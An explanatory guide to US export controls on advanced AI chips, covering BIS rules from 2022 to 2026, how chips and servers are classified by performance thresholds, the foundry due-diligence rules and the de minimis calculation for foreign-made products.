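# US export controls on advanced AI chips and on foreign-made products that contain them

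## What the controls are and how they came about

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or people, or for certain uses. The United States has long controlled exports of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. In October 2022 it extended these controls to the chips that companies use to train and run the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models, and to computers that contain those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

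These controls usually require the seller to apply for a license rather than banning the sale outright. BIS decides each application under a published policy, which can matter more than the license requirement itself. For example, under the rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) issued in October 2023, a seller needed a license to send the same chip to Saudi Arabia or to Shanghai. Applications for Saudi Arabia had a presumption of approval, unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company, while those for Shanghai had a presumption of denial.

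### Why AI chips, and the case against

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its concern was China's military, and it set out its reasoning again a year later. It argued that advanced chips and supercomputers help a state develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. Some of that help is raw computing power, and the rest comes from AI models, which can improve the design and use of such systems. BIS said Beijing aimed to use these models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

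Keeping finished chips out of China would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equivalent ones. In a press release on the 2023 rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore said it aimed to restrict China's ability both to buy and to manufacture advanced chips. This is why the US repeatedly issues rules on AI chips alongside rules on chipmaking machines.

The main argument against the controls is that they weaken the industry they are meant to keep ahead. SIA (2024), the trade association of US chip companies, told BIS that overseas markets account for 75% of US semiconductor sales, and that those sales pay for the research and factories behind the next generation of chips. A member of Congress had already passed on a constituent's related warning that if US firms could not sell, foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap. BIS replied that it shared the concern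 about controls that the United States imposes alone, and it narrowed some provisions. The 2018 Act treats US leadership in science and technology as a requirement of national security, so both sides can cite it.

The 75% figure covers every kind of chip and every foreign market, so it shows how exposed the industry is but is little help in estimating how many sales it has lost to the controls. The evidence that China can make substitutes of some kind is firmer. In May 2025 BIS warned companies worldwide against using three of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). BIS gave the warning because Huawei had, in its view, probably developed or produced the chips in violation of US controls. If so, the substitutes still depended on US technology. China's drive for its own chip industry also predates October 2022, so the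 existence of the Ascend line does not by itself show that the controls produced it, though they may have sped it up.

Companies also complained that the rules were too broad and complicated. One commenter told BIS that the 2022 text affected tens of millions of components, software items and technologies. Another said that only a small group of specialists could follow it, so smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but still simplified the chip definition. It was less willing to give companies more time, saying that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts.

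### The terms

Seven terms recur throughout the regulations. The examples here are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States, or releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside it | A company ships a server from Texas to Norway. |
| Re-export | Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | A distributor in Norway ships the server on to India. |
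| In-country transfer | A change of end use or end user within the same foreign country | A data center in Malaysia sells its servers to another Malaysian company. |
| License | BIS's permission for a particular transaction, often with conditions | BIS allows a seller to deliver 500 chips to a named buyer in Malaysia. |
| License exception | A standing permission in the EAR to go ahead without applying, if the transaction meets set conditions | A chip company sends unfinished chips to a manufacturer under License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing. |
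| Country group | A list of countries to which many rules can refer | A rule for Country Group D:5 covers a shipment to Shanghai without naming China. |
| Knowledge | Actual knowledge of a fact, or awareness of a high probability that it exists or will occur | A buyer with no data center asks for delivery to a freight forwarder near the Chinese border, and the seller ships without asking why. |

Country Group D:5 is the list of countries under US arms embargoes. It has 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Macau is not on the list, so the chip rules name Macau separately. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

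The definition of knowledge is important because many license requirements apply only to a party that has it. A seller cannot avoid those requirements by deliberately staying ignorant.

### Two separate questions

An item is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations) when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over it. This does not necessarily mean that anyone needs a license to move it, and BIS warns readers not to confuse the two in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

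The EAR apply to everything inside the United States, including goods in transit, and to everything of US origin wherever it is. They also apply to foreign-made products with enough controlled US content, and to certain foreign-made products that depend on specified US technology or software. A desk lamp made in Ohio is still subject to the EAR in a shop in Oslo, but the shopkeeper can sell it to almost anyone without a license. An advanced AI server in Oslo is also subject to the EAR. A Norwegian company can generally buy it for its own use without a license, but a buyer in Shanghai would need one.

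Someone whose product falls outside the EAR has no obligations under it and can skip the second question, although Treasury sanctions or the State Department's arms rules may still apply. If the product is covered, the answer to the second question can depend on the destination, the buyer, the buyer's parent company and the use.

### One chip in four countries

Suppose a company in California designs an AI chip and sends the design files to a foundry, a contract chipmaker, in Taiwan. Sending the files is an export of technology. The foundry makes the chip and a second Taiwanese firm packages it. The finished chip has never been in the United States, but it is subject to the EAR under one of BIS's foreign direct product rules because specified US technology, software or equipment was used to make it.

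The chip then goes to a factory in Mexico, where workers mount it on a board and build the board into a server. A foreign-made chip that meets the control limits and is subject to the EAR stays subject to them after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made board or server, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Otherwise, anyone could remove a chip from the controls by building it into another product.

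If the Mexican company then sells the server to a data center in Malaysia, the sale is a re-export. Since November 2026, such a sale has required a BIS license unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files monthly reports. The Mexican company has these obligations to a US agency because of one component, even if it bought only from a Taiwanese supplier and sold only to a Malaysian customer. A sale to a Norwegian company for its own use would ordinarily need no license, although the server would still be subject to the EAR.

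People along the chain also know different relevant facts and may never speak to each other. The Californian designer knows the chip's performance, the Mexican builder knows what else is in the server, and only the Malaysian operator knows who will use it.

### The rules since October 2022

BIS has expanded the chip controls "in fits and starts", in the words of Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It issued most of the measures below as interim final rules, which take effect before BIS responds to public comments. The dates given are release dates, except for the two January 2025 rules and the November 2026 rule, which have publication dates.

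| Date | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | It created classification numbers for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, and restricted chipmaking equipment and supercomputer work for China. |
| 17 October 2023 | It redrew the chip limits, extended the license requirement to more countries and listed further products that meet the same limits. |
| 2 December 2024 | It added high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment. |
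| 15 January 2025 | It published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. |
| 16 January 2025 | It set out further checks for foundries and chip packagers to make on the advanced chips they handle. |
| 12 May 2025 | It announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| January 2026 | It began to review applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, where it had presumed denial. |
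| 19 November 2026 | It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies and added license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and other countries. |

Some of these steps tightened the controls on chips directly, while others restricted the means of producing them. The December 2024 rule mostly did the latter. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new classification entries and eight revised ones. The rule also extended US jurisdiction to more products made outside the United States. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security presented the new procedures in its rule of 16 January 2025 as a response to public requests for guidance.

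### The AI Diffusion Rule

According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), the license requirement before 2025 covered about 40 countries, plus companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Five days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have managed the spread of computing power worldwide.

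The rule sorted countries into three tiers, with few restrictions on close allies, moderate ones on the second tier and severe ones on the third. A customer could still receive a limited amount of computing power each year without a license, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. The rule also controlled the weights of certain AI models, which are the numbers a developer sets during training to make the model work. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

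Most of the opposition came from countries and companies that the earlier controls had not targeted. Nvidia and AMD argued that limits on friendly countries would drive some of them to Chinese suppliers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. This was the same substitution argument, applied to buyers Washington wanted to keep as customers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the rule signaled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. The European Commission objected to the second-tier status of some EU members. The substitution argument was never tested, because BIS dropped the rule three days before the compliance date.

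According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS cited the burden on industry, harm to innovation and friction with second-tier governments, reasons close to the critics' own. It told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. News outlets and law firms prematurely reported that BIS had "rescinded" the rule. The announcement did not amend the regulations, and the notice took eighteen months to arrive. In the meantime, Morrison Foerster notes, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied, because some only codified older BIS guidance.

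In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent a draft of the replacement to other agencies for review, but it withdrew the draft in March without explanation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which cites a Reuters report. The draft tied the licensing procedure to the size of the purchase. An order of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have gone through quickly. An operator that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have needed government-to-government assurances and would have had to invest in US AI infrastructure.

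The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. In it, BIS states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and removes the worldwide license requirement. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also removed the control on model weights, two license exceptions and a special authorization for data centers. BIS kept License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing and, more important for anyone who builds products abroad, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Older summaries that describe the whole AI Diffusion Rule as no longer in effect are therefore wrong about the provision that determines whether the Mexican server is subject to US law.

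The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the new rule's text to unusual authors, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the wording suggests that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

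The press release and the rule also use "super intelligence" where BIS used to write "artificial intelligence". The change follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their documents. The full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows that the order defines the new term by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so an "SI chip" in the November rule is an AI chip and need not be any more powerful. Agencies do not have to rewrite earlier regulations, so both terms can appear in the EAR, and a search for one will miss provisions that use only the other.

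## Classifying the chip and the product that contains it

To tell which rules apply, the Mexican server builder in the earlier example has to find its product's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code for an entry on BIS's list of controlled items. Exporters normally work out the code themselves, but many companies copy the one their chip supplier publishes. A supplier's mistake can then carry over into every server built around the chip.

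ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and the fast memory they need, and ECCN 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain the chips. Some products belong under a different ECCN because of another feature, such as encryption, and are classified in a paragraph ending in ".z" under that ECCN. All of these classifications depend on the performance of individual chips, so classification starts with the chip even when the product is a finished machine.

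### Measuring the chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. This operation takes up most of a neural network's computing time. MacTOPS is the number of these operations, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the operation's largest input.

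Datasheets usually count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the advertised rate already includes the 2 in the formula. TPP is then the advertised rate, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

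TPP uses a chip's ordinary "dense" rate. Many chips can also skip zeros in the data, which lets manufacturers advertise a "sparse" rate twice as high.

The other measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and a packaged chip may contain several. The applicable area is the total area, in square millimeters, of the logic dies made with the three-dimensional transistors that chipmakers use at about 16 nanometers and below. It includes any parts of a logic die that the manufacturer has switched off, but not memory dies.

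A chip falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b if it meets both conditions in any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the two paragraphs in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule lists four changes, none of them to these limits. Paragraph .b covers what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a "gray zone" of less powerful chips, which a seller may be able to ship under a license exception after notifying BIS.

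Density replaced an earlier test based on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded by selling the A800 and H800 in China, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections. The density test also made it harder to get around the TPP limit by buying many small chips and combining them.

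### Four chips worked through

The rates and die areas below are the published figures for Nvidia's chips. The rates are all for 8-bit operations without sparsity. The H100 listed is the version for servers with Nvidia's fastest connections.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
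| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below every limit |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 661 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4080 (gaming) | 390 | 3,119 | 379 | 8.2 | Excluded as a gaming chip |

The H100 has more than three times the TPP needed for 3A090.a, and newer chips are further above it. The National Law Review (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at about 36,000, its B300 at about 54,000 and AMD's MI325X at 20,919. These chips are easy to classify without a careful calculation, but gaming cards, older data-center chips and chips that a manufacturer has deliberately slowed down need one.

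A chip below the limits is still on BIS's list if it is even modestly fast. It usually falls under ECCN 3A991, which requires a license for few destinations, but restrictions on particular buyers and uses can still apply.

### Chips that are not for data centers

A note to 3A090 excludes the RTX 4080 from paragraphs .a and .b because the chip is not designed or marketed for data centers and has a TPP below 4,800. Without the note, 3A090.a would cover it, because its TPP is above 1,600 and its performance density is above 5.92.

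Without this note, the controls would have covered many ordinary graphics cards, because small, efficient chips score highly on density even when they are poorly suited to training large models. The note also determines the classification of many processors for robots and vehicles.

A chip must meet both conditions to be excluded. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card, but its TPP is above 4,800, so it stays in 3A090.a and can at most qualify for a license exception. Nvidia later sold a slower version in China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Its density was still far above 5.92, so the card relied on the exclusion for chips outside data centers.

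The exclusion can leave a faster card outside 3A090 while a slower one falls under it. Nvidia's L4, a small data-center card, has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of about 6.6, which puts it in 3A090.a. The RTX 4070 Ti gaming card uses the same die design and has a higher TPP, about 2,570, but falls outside 3A090 because Nvidia did not design or market it for data centers.

For the same reason, a buyer's plans do not change the classification. Gaming cards keep their classification even if somebody puts a thousand of them in a warehouse, although the seller may then need a license because of the end use. A card can lose the exclusion if its manufacturer advertises it for data centers, even if most buyers play games on it.

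### The H20 and the April 2025 letters

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the October 2023 rule, using the H100's die with much of its computing capacity disabled. The H20's TPP of 2,368 was 1.3% below the 2,400 at which the first test in 3A090.b begins, and its density of 2.9 was below the 3.2 at which the second begins. The large die kept the density down. At the same TPP, a die smaller than 740 square millimeters would have put the chip in 3A090.b.

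The H20 was close to the fastest single-die data-center chip that Nvidia could sell in China without meeting 3A090. A data-center chip with a TPP above 2,400 avoids 3A090 only if its performance density is below 1.6, which requires at least 1,500 square millimeters of logic. Current chipmaking machines can print a die of at most about 858 square millimeters in one exposure.

TPP measures calculation, but calculation speed is often not the limit when a model is answering questions. Memory bandwidth can matter more, because the chip has to read large amounts of data from memory to produce each word. Although the H20 was weak for training, it was good for running models. It could read about 4 terabytes a second from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. It also kept the H100's 900-gigabyte-per-second connection to other chips, because BIS had dropped the connection test in 2023.

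BIS responded without changing 3A090. On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send the H20 to China and other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies headquartered there. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it imposed the requirement because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308.

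The EAR let BIS impose a license requirement by "informing" a company individually, by letter, that a transaction needs a license. The method is fast, and BIS can aim it at one product. But the letter binds only the companies BIS informs, and BIS does not normally publish it. A distributor that calculated the H20's TPP correctly in May 2025 would have found the chip below every limit, and nothing in the ECCN would have shown that its manufacturer could no longer ship it to China without a license.

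Nvidia said in July 2025 that the government had assured it of licenses under the requirement, and the government granted some in August.

For running models, BIS partly measured the wrong thing. A limit on memory bandwidth would have covered the H20, but it would also have given Nvidia a new threshold to design under, as the connection limit did with the A800 and the density limit did with the H20. Because the limits are published, companies can plan their products, including by building the best chip the limits allow.

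### Memory, alone and beside a processor

The October 2022 and 2023 rules covered the processors that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but not the memory itself. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that AI hardware needs both logic and memory, and that the earlier controls focused on logic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to HBM through paragraph 3A090.c.

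3A090.c covers memory with a memory bandwidth density above 2, measured as bandwidth in gigabytes a second divided by the area of the stack or package in square millimeters. A typical HBM3 stack delivers 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimeters, a density of about 7.4. A memory chip from an ordinary graphics card might deliver 64 gigabytes a second from a package of 168 square millimeters, or about 0.4. When BIS issued the rule, it said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

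Paragraph .c does not cover HBM packaged with a processor if the package's dominant function is processing. The package's classification then depends on the processor's own TPP and density, which is why the H20 could contain HBM and still fall outside 3A090. A stack attached only to a small logic die that controls the memory remains HBM.

The words "dominant function" leave some room for abuse. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that a supplier had packaged HBM with a cheap logic chip, using weak solder so that the buyer in China could remove the memory. A package that combines an oddly weak processor with a lot of expensive memory therefore warrants closer review.

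### From chip to board, server and other products

A computer, electronic assembly or component falls under 4A090.a if it contains at least one chip that meets the limits of 3A090.a. If it contains no such chip but has at least one that meets the limits of 3A090.b, it falls under 4A090.b. The H100 is a 3A090.a chip, so a circuit board with one H100 and a server with eight both fall under 4A090.a.

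The builder checks each chip against the limits separately. Eight H20s have a combined TPP of 18,944, higher than a single H100's, but a server containing them is not a 4A090 item because none of the chips meets the limits on its own. The combined TPP does matter for the November 2026 restriction on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

Many servers already fall under another ECCN because of a different feature, most commonly encryption, which has its own part of the control list. A company that classified its server there might overlook the AI chip inside. To prevent this, BIS added .z paragraphs to nine existing ECCNs in 2023. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) lists them.

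| ECCN | What the ordinary entry covers |
|---|---|
| 3A001.z | Electronic components, including many kinds of chip |
| 4A003.z | Digital computers and their assemblies |
| 4A004.z | Computers with unusual designs, such as optical computers |
| 4A005.z | Systems for delivering or controlling intrusion software |
| 5A002.z | Products with encryption |
| 5A004.z | Products for defeating or bypassing encryption |
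| 5A992.z | Mass-market products with encryption |
| 5D002.z and 5D992.z | Software related to encryption products |

A .z item fits the ordinary entry and also meets the performance limits of 3A090 or 4A090. If the Mexican company's server contains H100s and falls under the mass-market encryption entry, its code is 5A992.z. Without the AI chips it might be 5A992.c, which most buyers around the world can receive without a license. A buyer or customs officer who sees only "5A992" on the shipping documents cannot tell which code applies.

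### The Sophgo order

The calculations above require knowing what the finished chip can do. A foundry may not know this, because it works from a customer's design file and the customer can misdescribe the chip or its eventual buyer.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a die from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. Huawei had been on BIS's Entity List of restricted parties since 2019, and TSMC had stopped supplying it in 2020. TSMC alerted the US and Taiwanese governments. The die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer connected to the cryptocurrency equipment maker Bitmain, and TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

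Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made almost three million chips matching the design and that they had probably gone to Huawei. In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

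BIS published its new procedures for foundries at the same time as the Sophgo listing. Foundries could previously rely on what a customer said about a chip, but now they had to presume the chip was restricted until someone gave them a reason to conclude otherwise.

### The presumption for foundries and packaging companies

Under the presumption, a foundry or packaging company has to treat a logic chip as a 3A090.a item if it is made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with three-dimensional transistors. As Morrison Foerster explains, the company also has to presume that the chip is designed or marketed for data centers. A foundry therefore can't simply accept a customer's statement that the chip is for gaming.

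The January 2025 rule offered three ways out:

- An approved or authorized designer could attest that the chip fell below the limits of 3A090.a.
- A foundry that packaged the chip itself, outside China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, could confirm that it contained fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list could confirm the same thing. If the package contained no HBM, the limit would rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

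The foundry calculates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimeter, then adding the results for all the dies in the package. At 90 million transistors per square millimeter, a plausible figure for a 7-nanometer process, a 100-square-millimeter die has 9 billion transistors and a 400-square-millimeter die has 36 billion. The 30-billion-transistor limit separates phone processors from large AI chips fairly well. Apple's A17 Pro phone chip has 19 billion transistors, and the H100 has 80 billion. Some high-end laptop processors also exceed the limit.

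This test would have been useful in the Sophgo case, because a foundry knows the size of the die and the process it used without asking anyone. A customer can lie about performance or buyers much more easily than about area. But the limit applies to the final package, and a customer can order several smaller dies and have another company combine them, in which case the foundry depends on the packaging company's honesty.

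#### Who can give the attestation

Approved designers are companies that BIS has cleared and listed by name. The first list included Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. A company applies to a committee of US agencies, which decides whether to add it.

According to Holland & Knight, a company can have temporary status as an authorized designer only if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of US allies and partners. A Chinese subsidiary or parent can disqualify a company that otherwise appears eligible, so the foundry has to check both the designer's location and its ultimate parent.

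Authorized designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. Designers that apply by then may remain authorized for another 180 days. BIS expected the extension to produce 20 more approved designers. If a company misses the deadline, its foundry may no longer be able to accept the company's own classification of its chip, even if the chip has nothing to do with AI.

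#### What changed in November 2026

The remote access rule removed the two transistor-count routes for designers that are located in, or have their ultimate parent headquartered in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The National Law Review (2026) says that such a designer now generally has to be approved or authorized. For example, a Singaporean company can no longer clear a 10-billion-transistor phone chip by showing that its transistor count is low.

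BIS also added a license requirement for sending an advanced chip under 3A090.a to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. The requirement also covers chips that the foundry must presume fall under 3A090.a. A foundry in Taiwan could therefore need a US license to send such a chip to Norway. Holland & Knight singles out Israeli designers, which cannot be authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

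The foundry TSMC quickly began halting some Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer had a US license, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers would mostly have to use older 28- and 40-nanometer processes. TSMC said only that it knew of the rules and would comply where they applied.

The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) describes a wider pause that also affected non-Chinese designers, citing a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had not confirmed. A source in that report said the rule affected chips for phones, self-driving cars and other consumer products. The number of shipments and the length of the delays are unknown, so the report is better evidence of confusion in the first week than of lasting damage.

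The 16-nanometer presumption dates from January 2025, and the November rule took away ways of overcoming it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* overstates what was new by presenting the presumption as an expansion to all chips. Because the presumption itself was not new, a company in Germany with authorized status can carry on much as before, although a designer may still have phone chips stuck in Taiwan.

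It is also unclear how strictly foundries had followed the 2025 version. In August 2026 a member of the House was still asking the government to enforce it, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

### Common errors

Most mistakes leave a trace in the classification worksheet or shipping documents.

| Error | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
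| Using the sparse rate | The RTX 4080 appears to have a TPP of 6,240 and lands in 3A090.a. | The datasheet has a footnote saying "with sparsity", and the TPP is twice the correct figure. |
| Doubling the advertised rate again | The H20 appears to have a TPP of 4,736 and lands in 3A090.b. | The worksheet multiplies an advertised rate by 2. |
| Using the wrong precision | At 67 trillion operations and 32 bits, the H100 appears to have a TPP of 2,144 and falls outside 3A090. | The worksheet tests only one bit length. |
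| Using the area of the whole package | A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 400 mm² of logic has a density of 5. A package area of 2,500 mm² reduces it to 0.8. | The area is larger than the logic dies combined. |
| Excluding every gaming card | The seller treats the RTX 4090 as outside 3A090. | The file says "consumer product" but gives no TPP. |
| Adding up the chips in a server | A server with eight H20s appears to be a 4A090 item. | The worksheet compares a server's total with a limit for one chip. |
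| Stopping at the encryption entry | A server with H100s appears as 5A992.c. | The parts list includes a 3A090 chip, but the server's code has no .z. |
| Using the 2022 test | The A800 appears to be outside 3A090. | The worksheet refers to a connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second. |

Misclassifying an RTX 4080 as controlled may lose a sale or lead to an unnecessary license application, but misclassifying an H100 as uncontrolled can lead to a violation with every shipment. Using the wrong precision is especially dangerous because the error is hard to spot when the figures come from a genuine datasheet and the multiplication is correct.

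A company that is still unsure can request an official classification through BIS's online filing system, as Braumiller Group's *Counting Your Chips* (2026) explains. The request should include the dense rate at each bit length, the area of every logic die and the manufacturer's marketing material. BIS's answer establishes the ECCN of the item described, but not whether a particular sale needs a license.

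## Counting US-made content in a foreign product

A foreign-made product can be subject to the EAR in more than one way, including by containing enough controlled US-origin content. Under BIS's *Part 734*, a company may not rely on a classification or an advisory opinion as a finding that an item is subject to the EAR, and must determine that separately.

Under the de minimis rule in § 734.4, a product is outside the EAR if its controlled US content is worth 25% or less of its value. The limit is 10% for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which cover countries that the United States lists as supporters of terrorism or embargoes unilaterally, such as Iran and Cuba. China is in neither group, so the 25% limit applies even though China is under a US arms embargo.

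The rule applies only to foreign-made products, so it excludes a server built in Texas, even if most of its parts came from Asia. A foreign-made product that passes the rule's test can still be subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule, as products with AI chips usually are. The examples below therefore use US-made accelerators, the cards that carry AI chips.

### The steps

BIS sets out the method in a supplement to Part 734:

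1. Find the ECCN of each US-origin part in the product.
2. Keep only the parts that would need a license if someone sent them to the product's destination on their own. These are the controlled content.
3. Value those parts at their fair market price where the builder makes the product.
4. Value the finished product at its fair market price where the builder sells it.
5. Divide the first value by the second and compare the result with the limit.

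The builder can skip the calculation if the finished product would not need a license for its destination anyway.

A builder assesses US parts "in the form in which you received them". If it buys finished accelerator cards, it uses the classification and price of the whole card, including the memory and circuit board, rather than those of the bare chip. US technology and source code that engineers used to design or produce the product, such as a chip design from California, do not count toward the US share of a server.

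The builder can include bundled US software in the calculation only if the software is lightly controlled or not on BIS's control list. The builder has to assess any other US software separately.

### The same part can count for one country and not another

A US-made part counts as controlled content in a foreign product if the part itself would need a license for the product's destination. A US-made accelerator with a 3A090.a chip needs a license for China, so it counts in a machine going to Shanghai. It does not count in a machine going to Norway, because it needs no license there. It has counted for Malaysia since the November 2026 rule. Almost every US part counts for Cuba, even an ordinary power supply, because the embargo covers nearly all goods.

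A part also doesn't count if the seller could ship it under License Exception GBS, which covers certain goods going to a broad list of countries. BIS names no other license exception here, so a US-made gaming card as fast as the RTX 4090 would count in a product bound for China even if another exception allowed the seller to ship the card there.

The calculation also leaves out Part 744 of the EAR, which restricts particular buyers and uses. The worldwide license requirement for chips going to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent is in § 744.23, as Holland & Knight notes. If a Mexican builder sells a server full of US-made accelerators to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Norway, the server's controlled content is therefore zero under the supplement's wording, even though sending the accelerators there on their own would need a license. The foreign direct product rule might still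 cover the server.

### Two products, three destinations

The first product is a $200,000 factory inspection machine with one US-made accelerator worth $30,000. The second is a $350,000 server with US-made accelerators worth $250,000. Neither has any other US parts.

30,000 ÷ 200,000 = 15%

250,000 ÷ 350,000 = 71%

| Destination | Limit | Inspection machine | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 25% | 15%, outside the EAR on this test | 71%, subject to the EAR |
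| Cuba | 10% | 15%, subject to the EAR | 71%, subject to the EAR |
| Norway | 25% | 0%, outside the EAR on this test | 0%, outside the EAR on this test |

The server is far over both limits. To bring its US share down to 25%, the builder would have to sell it for a genuine market price of $1 million. A machine built mainly to hold AI chips will rarely fall within the limit for a destination where the chips are controlled, because the chips account for most of its price.

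Expensive products with other purposes can pass much more easily. A $2 million medical scanner could contain 16 of the $30,000 accelerators, worth $480,000, and have a US share of 24%. Those accelerators would cost almost twice as much as the ones in the server that failed. Because the de minimis rule measures the chips' share of the price, a product can contain more computing power if the rest of it costs more.

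### When no share is small enough

For some products, § 734.4 removes the percentage limits. One US part can then bring the whole product under the EAR.

For example, there is generally no minimum share of US content for a foreign-made drone that contains a US part from the "600 series" (BIS's entries for less sensitive military items) and is going to Country Group D:5. The same applies to the equivalent entries for spacecraft. For minor parts in these entries, the list of destinations is shorter but still includes China and Russia.

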